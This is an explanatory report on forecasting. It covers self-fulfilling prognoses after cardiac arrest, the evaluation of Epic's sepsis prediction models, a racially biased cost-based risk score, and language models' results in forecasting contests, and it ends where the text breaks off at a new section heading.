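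A hopeful forecast is easier to refute, because doctors who expect a recovery continue treatment and find out if the patient never wakes. They therefore see many cases in which they were too hopeful and very few in which they were too pessimistic, so experience alone could make them steadily more pessimistic. In the radiotherapy example, a model could harm patients and keep good accuracy, but the harm showed in its calibration until the centre retrained it. When doctors withdraw treatment from everyone with a poor forecast, the harm doesn't show in the calibration either.

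Mertens points out that intensive care doctors often know that a forecast could fulfil itself, but may still act on it because prolonged treatment can harm the patient and use resources that other patients need. She thinks doctors and researchers can reasonably make such judgements under uncertainty, but holds them responsible for recognising that they cannot learn from the resulting deaths whether they were right.

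Her account also covers some diagnoses, because she counts any uncertain statement that people rely on as a prediction. She notes that people may trust a diagnosis more than a forecast because it concerns the present. A family who hears "severe brain damage" may agree to withdrawing life support as readily as one who hears "she will not wake up". Withdrawal doesn't make a mistaken diagnosis of brain damage true, however. It removes only the evidence about the forecast the family drew from the diagnosis, that the patient would not wake up.

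### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to fill in the missing outcomes with expert opinion. They studied 2,391 people who were comatose after a cardiac arrest and were treated at one American academic hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital. Another 340 had clearly poor outcomes, either leaving hospital still unresponsive or meeting the criteria for brain death. The remaining 1,431 died, and it was uncertain whether they could have recovered.

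The paper's abstract describes these 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal of treatment, but according to its breakdown, doctors withdrew treatment in 867 cases because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or a further arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors may have held back treatments such as dialysis.

The team recruited 38 international experts and showed them the cases by video conference, in groups of three or four. The experts saw the brain scans and the recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG), and could ask for more details from the patient's records. Each then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

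| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | Every expert gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 patients (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31.0%) | 70 patients (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14.2%) | 18 patients (1.3%) |

If each of the 913 patients behind the 63.8% figure had a 1% chance of recovery, about 9 of them would have recovered, not nearly two-thirds of the whole group. The table allows a slightly better calculation. If we take the lowest chance in each band, the most pessimistic expert estimates for each patient add up to about 6 recoveries among the 1,431 patients, and the most optimistic add up to about 37. Both totals are minimums, since an estimate of "10% or more" could mean 30%, but they show how much the expected number of recoveries depends on which expert is right.

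The 63.8% also depends on how many experts reviewed each case. Suppose three experts each picked 30% of patients at random and gave them a 1% or greater chance of recovery. Then 66% of patients would receive at least one such estimate, close to the figure that Elmer and colleagues report. But only about 3% would receive three, compared with the 15.9% on whom all the experts agreed. So the experts were responding to real differences between patients, and the unanimous cases are more convincing.

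These estimates are still opinions about events that nobody observed. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made death seem more inevitable than it was. They had also trained in hospitals that withdraw treatment, so their own judgement developed without the feedback that Mertens describes. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave slightly lower estimates than outsiders, which may reflect local pessimism or the outsiders' unfamiliarity with the hospital.

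To check the estimates, Elmer and colleagues showed the same experts 34 cases again at least a year later, and the answers were usually the same. They also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The typical estimate for these patients was above 50%, and none was below 25%. The experts could thus recognise people who were doing well, but that doesn't show whether a 1% estimate should have been 0.1% or 5%, and most decisions to withdraw treatment depend on differences of that size.

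Researchers who study recovery have to assign an outcome to each of the 1,431. If they count them all as poor outcomes, they assume that every forecast was right, and the recovery rate for the whole group is 26%. If they count them all as possible recoveries, the figure rises to 86%. Elmer and colleagues consider that range too wide to be useful.

### Comparing hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment

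Hospitals in South Korea and parts of Italy rarely withdraw life-sustaining treatment after a cardiac arrest, so their patients can show what happens when doctors see the same bad signs but continue treatment. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, used this difference to look for self-fulfilling forecasts.

They started with 497 patients from two large trials that allowed withdrawal of life support. Doctors had withdrawn it from all 497 more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because of a poor neurological forecast. The possible controls were 975 patients from a Korean registry and 245 from an Italian study. The team used details such as age, the length of the arrest and whether anyone had witnessed it to estimate each patient's probability of withdrawal, then paired patients with controls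 who had similar probabilities.

Both members of a pair also had to have the same number of unfavourable signs from the 2021 European guideline. There are six of these signs:

- no reaction of the pupils to light and no blink when something touches the eye
- no response in the brain's cortex to electrical stimulation of a nerve
- a severely abnormal EEG
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that injured nerve cells release
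- continuous muscle jerks across the body within the first 72 hours
- extensive injury on a brain scan

The table gives the results after six months. A good recovery means independence in basic daily activities.

| Patients compared | Pairs | Good recovery after withdrawal | Good recovery among controls | Controls alive with severe disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korean controls | 133 | 0 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
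| Two or more signs, Italian controls | 69 | 0 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, Korean controls | 298 | 1 (0.3%) | 55 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| Any number of signs, Italian controls | 166 | 0 | 43 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

The first two rows support the doctors' forecasts. No patient with at least two signs recovered well, even where treatment continued. Neither did any of the 413 possible controls with at least two signs, including those the team could not match. This doesn't prove that a good recovery is impossible, because a group of this size would still contain none about 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.7%. But it is far better evidence for the forecasts than any number of deaths after treatment was withdrawn.

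Even in this group, withdrawal changed what happened to some patients. All of the matched patients whose life support was withdrawn died, while between 15% and 25% of their controls survived with severe disability. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 69 of the 303 withdrawn patients with two or more signs would have survived with severe disability. So the distinction between Avery and Blake depends on what the doctors predicted. Withdrawal did not change whether a forecast of "no good recovery" came true, but it made a forecast of "death" come true for roughly a quarter of these patients. Whether they would have wanted to survive with such a disability depends on their values, not on either forecast.

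The last two rows need more care because the paper describes them inconsistently. The abstract says that the 0.3% and the 18–26% refer to patients with an indeterminate prognosis, meaning no more than one sign, but the results section and the table say that they cover all matched patients, regardless of their number of signs. The table of patient characteristics confirms the second description, since 150 of the 298 Korean pairs and 72 of the 166 Italian pairs had at least two signs.

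The difference matters because nobody with two or more signs recovered well. All 55 good recoveries among the Korean controls must have come from the other 148 patients, a rate of 37%. The 43 good recoveries among the Italian controls came from the other 94, a rate of 46%. For patients whose prognosis was truly uncertain, the gap between withdrawal and continued treatment is therefore about twice as large as the abstract suggests.

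Withdrawal may not explain all of it. Doctors typically withdrew life support from the trial patients on the sixth day. The matching did not account for whether a control was still unconscious by then, and someone who wakes on the third day has a much better outlook than someone still in a coma on the sixth. The controls had also undergone fewer tests, typically two or three compared with four, and doctors sometimes stop testing because a patient has woken up. Doctors in the trials may also have seen other bad signs that the researchers had no data on.

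Another of the paper's comparisons is a reason for caution. The team estimated that up to 88 of the withdrawn patients would have recovered well with continued treatment. That is about 3% of the 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials, so the trials should have had a slightly lower rate of good recovery than the Korean and Italian groups. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched all eligible patients, including those whose life support was never withdrawn, the rate was 31% to 32% in both the trials and the comparison groups. Differences in care could hide a gap of three percentage points, but the comparison doesn't show one.

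The evidence that the two-sign rule is reliable is therefore strong. The evidence that some patients with fewer than two signs died unnecessarily is suggestive, but it raises serious doubt about the forecast for that group. Researchers could not have reached either conclusion from the records of hospitals that routinely withdraw treatment, because almost everyone with a poor forecast dies there. Because practice differs between countries, they could check the same forecast where doctors had not acted on it.

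### What current guidelines advise

*European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two-sign rule. Doctors should consider a poor outcome likely only if the patient is still unconscious at least 72 hours after the heart restarted, has at least two of the six signs, and is not affected by sedatives or anything else that could mimic brain injury.

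Three studies with a total of 1,791 patients tested the 2021 version of the rule and found a false positive rate of 0%, with a margin of error of up to 3.7%. As the example of the 200 patients showed, a rate of 0% means little where doctors withdraw treatment from everyone with a poor forecast. But one of the three studies used a Korean registry in which only 0.9% of patients had treatment withdrawn, so its result is much more informative. Lagebrant and colleagues drew their Korean controls from the same registry, so the two findings are partly based on the same patients.

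The rule avoids wrongly predicting a poor outcome by leaving many patients without a forecast. In the validation studies, almost half of patients were classed as indeterminate, and 21% of those recovered. Most of the signs are missing in many patients who do badly. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* reports that absent pupil and eye reflexes identify only about 20% of patients with a poor outcome, and an absent cortical response identifies 30% to 65%.

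To reduce this uncertainty, Nolan and colleagues added signs of a good outcome to the 2025 procedure. These include purposeful movement in response to pain, a normal level of neuron-specific enolase, and a nearly normal EEG. *The neurological phoenix* reviews the new guideline and says that it also formally recognises indeterminate outcomes, which call for prolonged observation. A hospital that follows this advice keeps treating the patients whose outcomes it can forecast least reliably, and so learns what happens to them.

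Under the guideline, doctors should also discuss the neurological forecast separately from the decision to withdraw treatment. That decision should take account of the patient's age, other illnesses and preferences. In Mertens's terms, this puts a deliberate step between believing a forecast and using it. Resuscitation Council UK gives the same advice.

In its guideline, the American Heart Association recommends waiting longer. It considers it reasonable to combine the test results no earlier than 72 hours after the patient has returned to normal temperature and stopped receiving sedatives. For patients who were cooled, this usually means at least five days after the heart restarted. At the hospital that Elmer and colleagues studied, half of the withdrawals of life support for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. The association also warns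 that self-fulfilling prophecies affect many of the studies behind the tests.

### Automated measurements and forecasts

Some software in this field measures a single sign. Cameras called pupillometers record how strongly and quickly the pupils react to light, and the American Heart Association accepts their readings as one input among several. Nolan and colleagues describe programs that measure brain swelling on a CT scan by comparing the density of grey and white matter. In the few studies so far, these programs were at least as accurate as people measuring by hand, but researchers have not agreed on the best method.

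These measurements are closer to diagnoses than to forecasts, because an expert can measure the same scan again and find out whether the program was wrong, even if the patient has died. But withdrawing life support prevents anyone from testing the prediction that a patient with a swollen brain will not recover.

Mertens also describes software that continuously monitors a patient's EEG and itself labels the expected outcome good, poor or uncertain. Staff can read the label on the monitor without analysing the EEG themselves, and relatives sometimes see it before the neurologist has spoken to them. She warns that people may then accept the forecast by default, which would meet her first condition.

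As in the ECMO example, a model trained on hospital records can also learn from deaths that earlier forecasts caused. Elmer and colleagues suggest that developers could replace the missing outcomes with expert estimates, carefully accounting for disagreement between experts. Withdrawal of treatment would then no longer always count in the training data as proof that a patient could not have recovered. But the model would rely on the judgement of experts who have rarely seen what happens when treatment continues, so developers would still need to test it on patients like those in the Korean registry.

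## Sepsis alerts and other hospital risk scores that failed

Sepsis forecasts should be much easier to test than forecasts of recovery after cardiac arrest. Sepsis usually appears within hours or days of a patient's arrival, a large hospital can have more than a thousand cases a year, and doctors don't stop treatment because of a high score. Yet hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis forecast that later did badly in independent tests.

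Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis forecast, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. The company's electronic health record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Every 20 minutes, the model used the data in a patient's record to score the patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Each hospital chose the score at which its staff received an alert, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

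### The first independent test

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration.

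Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total, and 843 of those (12%) involved sepsis. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Flagging 18% of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model caught fewer than twice as many as random flagging would have.

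An Epic spokesperson replied that clinicians often recognise septic patients themselves, and that the model is meant to find the harder cases they might miss, according to TechTarget, a health technology news site. The 2021 study measured something close to this. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of the sepsis cases and one in every 38 patients it flagged.

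### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so evaluators have to choose a definition. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when clinicians intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are imprecise and don't capture what matters to a hospital or its patients. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may have no billing code, in which case the evaluation doesn't count the model's failure to flag her as an error.

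This difference could account for much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. A study by Cull and colleagues, described in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), also used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the first version. But that study took place in a different hospital system, so the definition may not be the only reason for the higher AUC.

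Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the definition by applying three definitions of sepsis to the same patients. They used the second version of the model, which Epic released in November 2022 and which hospitals can train on their own records. It scored 198,494 patient visits at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals over almost six months in 2024, and no clinician saw the scores.

| Definition | Main use | What marks the onset | Cases | AUC |
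|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | A culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Depending on the definition of sepsis, the AUC varied by nine points and the number of cases by more than a factor of two. The AUC was highest under SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3. But only about 7% of alerts were correct under SEP-1, compared with about 11% under Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients met the SEP-1 definition.

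Under two of the three definitions, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert can cause its own prediction to be counted as correct. Suppose a patient with a fever and mildly abnormal kidney tests would have recovered without treatment. If the alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, she now meets the definition and the alert counts as a success, even though her illness is the same. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids this problem because doctors don't see the alerts.

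### Scores that follow the doctor

The first version of the model had a more basic problem with timing. Its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected sepsis. When doctors suspect sepsis, they measure lactate in the blood, send blood cultures to the laboratory and often start antibiotics before the results are back. These steps are entered in the patient's record, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs.

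A model can learn a lot from what doctors do. Yang and colleagues describe research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and records of the care team's activity. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full health record.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this affected the Epic model in 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They took the model's highest score for each hospitalisation, then repeated this using only scores from before progressively earlier cut-offs, ending with the first order for lactate, a blood culture, antibiotics or fluids.

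| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before doctors acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row mostly measures recognition of sepsis that was already present. The second is the usual test of a forecast and closely matches the 2021 result. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Many of the scores in the second row therefore came too late to give them new information. In the third row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so the alert carried no information.

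Kamran and colleagues suggest that the Epic model depended on clinicians' suspicions. They have strong evidence that it failed before doctors acted, but weaker evidence for this explanation, because early scores are also based on less data. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders for tests and drugs on file when doctors first acted, compared with 79 when she met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 at the same cut-off. So about nine of the 15 points the Epic model lost may reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier from less information, and about six may reflect its greater dependence on doctors.

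The way the team scored each hospitalisation may also have lowered the early figures. Patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours, which gave them far longer to reach a high score by chance than patients with sepsis, who typically met the criteria five hours after arrival. This could explain why the AUC fell slightly below 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

Other evidence suggests that the alerts came late. TechTarget reported on a comparison at five hospitals, which found that the first version was less timely and missed more cases than SIRS and SOFA, two simple checklists that clinicians already used. In another study, *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics, on average seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that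 gives five hours' warning of that onset would alert them two hours after they wanted to start treatment. However, clinicians may be slower to notice sepsis on a busy ward than in a prepared case description.

### One patient, many forecasts

A model that updates every 15 or 20 minutes makes hundreds of forecasts during a long stay, and evaluators have to decide which to count. Suppose a patient triggers a false alarm on each of her first six days in hospital, then a seventh alert five hours before she develops sepsis. An evaluator who checks only whether the model flagged her before onset records one success and omits the six false alarms, even though a nurse may have responded to each of them.

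*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The study used the second version of the Epic model without local training, again running silently.

The first analysis used one score per patient, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The second analysis tested, for every patient in every hour, whether the highest score from the previous two hours predicted the onset of sepsis in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

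Many hospitals let staff mute an alert after dismissing it. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell further, to 0.53, although the model's calculations were the same in all three analyses. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger false alarms first, and muting alerts after a false alarm can suppress a later, correct one.

The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 is unusually large. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.84 when Dutta and colleagues judged each forecast separately over the next eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues point out that those hospitals had trained the model on their own patients. The Tufts method was also stricter, because it calculated the AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Scores and true risk are both highest soon after arrival, which raises an AUC calculated across all hours together but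 not one calculated within each hour.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a different model, a neural network trained on American intensive care records and tested on 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUC was 0.67 when the evaluators counted every hourly forecast with a six-hour horizon, and 0.61 when they counted only the one made six hours before onset. The model's AUC on American test patients had been 0.84, so moving it to Germany mattered more than the choice of evaluation method.

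### The newer model at four health systems

The largest test of the second version had more encouraging results. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had trained the model on its own past patients. To compare the systems, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

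| Health system | AUC before sepsis | AUC before doctors acted | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the second version did better at every one. The more important improvement is in the third column, where removing the scores that came after an order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture barely lowered the second version's AUC. Its scores therefore did not just reflect what doctors already suspected. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the site.

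Dutta and colleagues also report that their results held up when they used only scores from before treatment, but their evidence is weaker. They dated Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or antibiotics, so discarding scores after those orders removed very little. When they discarded scores after the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, though some of that fall may come from a change in which patients remained in the analysis.

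The newer model still produces many false alarms. At the four health systems, staff would have had to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. This is close to the ratio at Tufts, so the studies' workload estimates differ far less than their AUCs.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model gives no usable warning for them and catches 60% of the rest, it catches about 42% of all cases.

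The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the patients Michigan catches with a threshold of 14. The scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities anyway, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5 percentage points under the Sepsis-3 definition. Only 2.9% of patients had sepsis, so a program that gave everyone a risk of 0% would have had a smaller gap.

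Differences between patients explain part of this variation, because sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in very ill patients. The model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worst at the two specialist centres, whose patients tended to have more complicated illnesses. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern in an earlier study of the first version, which covered more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. Accuracy was lower in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions.

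A review by researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, looked at all of Epic's predictive tools. It combined 22 outside evaluations covering 2.3 million patients, and TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the average AUCs:

- 0.79 for unplanned intensive care or death on the ward
- 0.76 for the need for end-of-life care
- 0.70 for unplanned readmission
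- 0.65 for sepsis
- 0.62 for missed appointments

For sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, these averages were below the lowest figures Epic had reported. Epic replied that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. The objection is fair for sepsis, because the review's search for studies ended in August 2025, before the four-system results appeared. But more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first sepsis model that month, so its record still mattered to their patients.

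### Could successful treatment explain the low accuracy?

When doctors act on an alert and prevent sepsis, the alert can look like a false alarm. Wong, Otles and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2021 study of the first Epic model by excluding hospitalisations that were eligible for alerts. Kamran and colleagues included them and found nearly the same AUC, 0.62 instead of 0.63.

Doctors may still have prevented some cases without an alert, for example by treating an infection before it damaged organs. If the model had given those patients high scores, they would count as false alarms. This could make the 12% figure too pessimistic, but it can't explain the 1,709 patients who developed sepsis without ever reaching the threshold, because preventing sepsis in some patients doesn't make the model miss it in others.

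In the four-system study, clinicians saw the alerts, so their actions could have affected the results in either direction. Preventing sepsis would have made the model look worse, while ordering extra cultures and antibiotics would have turned some false alarms into recorded cases and made it look better. Wong and colleagues consider the second effect a real risk, but found that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites. The new alert had also replaced an existing one, with no other change to the staff's routine. The rate could have stayed steady because the two effects cancelled out, but the silent test at Mass General Brigham, where nobody could have acted on the scores, found a similar AUC of 0.89.

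### Whether patients did better

An accurate alert is useful only if it improves care, and there is little evidence that the Epic model does. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner with the first version of the model than without it. But Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after their hospitals introduced the alert, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards.

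Dutta and colleagues caution that the Cull study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record milder cases. That alone could produce a large apparent benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die, so the odds of death are 20 to 80. The next year, 20 of 100 similar patients die, but staff also record 60 mild cases, all of whom survive. The odds are now 20 to 140, which is 43% lower, although the alert has saved nobody. A randomised trial could rule this out. The four-system study wasn't designed to measure deaths, so it can't show whether the better model saves more lives.

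### A score that predicted the wrong thing

A forecast can also harm patients when it accurately predicts a badly chosen target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from nurses. The extra care was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

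Predicting cost looked reasonable because cost and illness usually rise together. But on average the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose two patients have the same diabetes and heart disease, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. An accurate forecast of cost gives the first patient priority, even though the second may need the extra help more.

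Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the records of a large academic hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If the programme had selected equally ill patients at equal rates, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%.

The researchers found the error by comparing the scores with patients' health. Comparing them with actual costs would not have exposed it, even with more data or a longer wait, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

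### Which failures are peculiar to forecasts

Most of these failures could also affect a diagnostic tool. A program that detects sepsis already present would also face competing definitions of sepsis, and its alerts could create cases if the definition includes doctors' orders. A diagnostic tool can also learn from billing codes or other poor substitutes for illness, and it can lose accuracy in a new hospital, as the neural network did in Berlin. Evaluators of either kind of tool have to examine the reference standard and test the tool again locally.

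Yang and colleagues distinguish the problem of timing from ordinary data leakage, in which a model sees information that didn't exist at the moment of prediction. A score calculated at one o'clock can legitimately use the fact that a doctor ordered a blood culture at noon. That order is good evidence for a diagnosis, and a second opinion that agrees with the doctor may still be useful, but an early warning that comes after the order is too late. Forecasts, unlike diagnoses, therefore need to be tested using only what was known before anyone acted. For the first Epic model, moving the cut-off from discharge to before anyone acted lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.47, a much larger change than the nine points that separated the three definitions.

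Forecasting also differs from diagnosis because the predicted event might be prevented, and because someone must choose how far ahead to predict. A model that checks a single scan for a tumour produces one result for one moment, while a sepsis model produces a new prediction every few minutes, and each prediction can be right for one period and wrong for another.

The Epic model could still be tested quickly, because its outcomes were known within days and Michigan already had the scores and records needed to test it. But hospitals had been using the first version for about three years before the 2021 study appeared, and the first large validation of the second version at several health systems came more than three years after its release.

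## Language models as forecasters of events

A hospital risk score forecasts one kind of event, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a probability for almost any event someone can describe in words. In early 2026, bots on the online forecasting platform Metaculus forecast how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. These questions resolve within months, so contests can test language models far sooner than anyone can test a five-year cancer score.

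### How a language model makes a forecast

Most forecasting systems pair an ordinary language model with software that collects information for it. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, this has been the most successful approach in tournaments, even though the start-up Mantic knew of nobody who had trained the models specifically to forecast.

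Metaculus runs 65 bots of its own with a shared prompt. For yes-or-no questions, the prompt contains the question, some background, the exact criteria for settling it, a summary of recent news and the date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

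Stronger systems add more steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi AI. It breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for current documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. Other systems take the median of the forecasts, which one extreme estimate affects less than it affects the average. If five estimates are 4%, 6%, 7%, 10% and 60%, the median is 7% and the average is 17.4%.

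### How contests score the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains the benchmark's index with simple cases. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who says 50% every time scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9. A forecaster could get the same score by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. That forecaster's Brier score would be (1 − 0.689)² = 0.097.

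Metaculus compares two forecasters, or two teams, with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 66%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.66) = −9.5. An average score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and an average of −1 means about 1% less.

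### Results in 2026

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the spring season, two people finished ahead of the best AI, which came from the start-up Preseen. But each season has only about fifty questions, and the blogger Scott Alexander warns in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large part. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons, although he works with Preseen and might be expected to give them more weight.

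Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Every question resolved between January and May. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten bots by their results on the other questions, so that lucky answers on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

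*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each contest since 2024, including the latest, which used questions from May to August 2026.

| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
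| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935, but that doesn't prove the teams are equally good. A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true lead of about six points for either side. They rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team made it worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

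ForecastBench shows a similar result, but its evidence is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters. By October, according to Harford, the best specialised systems scored 68.8, a typical person 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty with a statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

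Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, disputes that language models have caught up with human forecasters. The firm reports in *Not So Fast* that no language model has matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it concedes the sample is small. It also cites professional forecasters' large leads over the models on Metaculus, but those leads had disappeared by spring 2026.

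### From months to years

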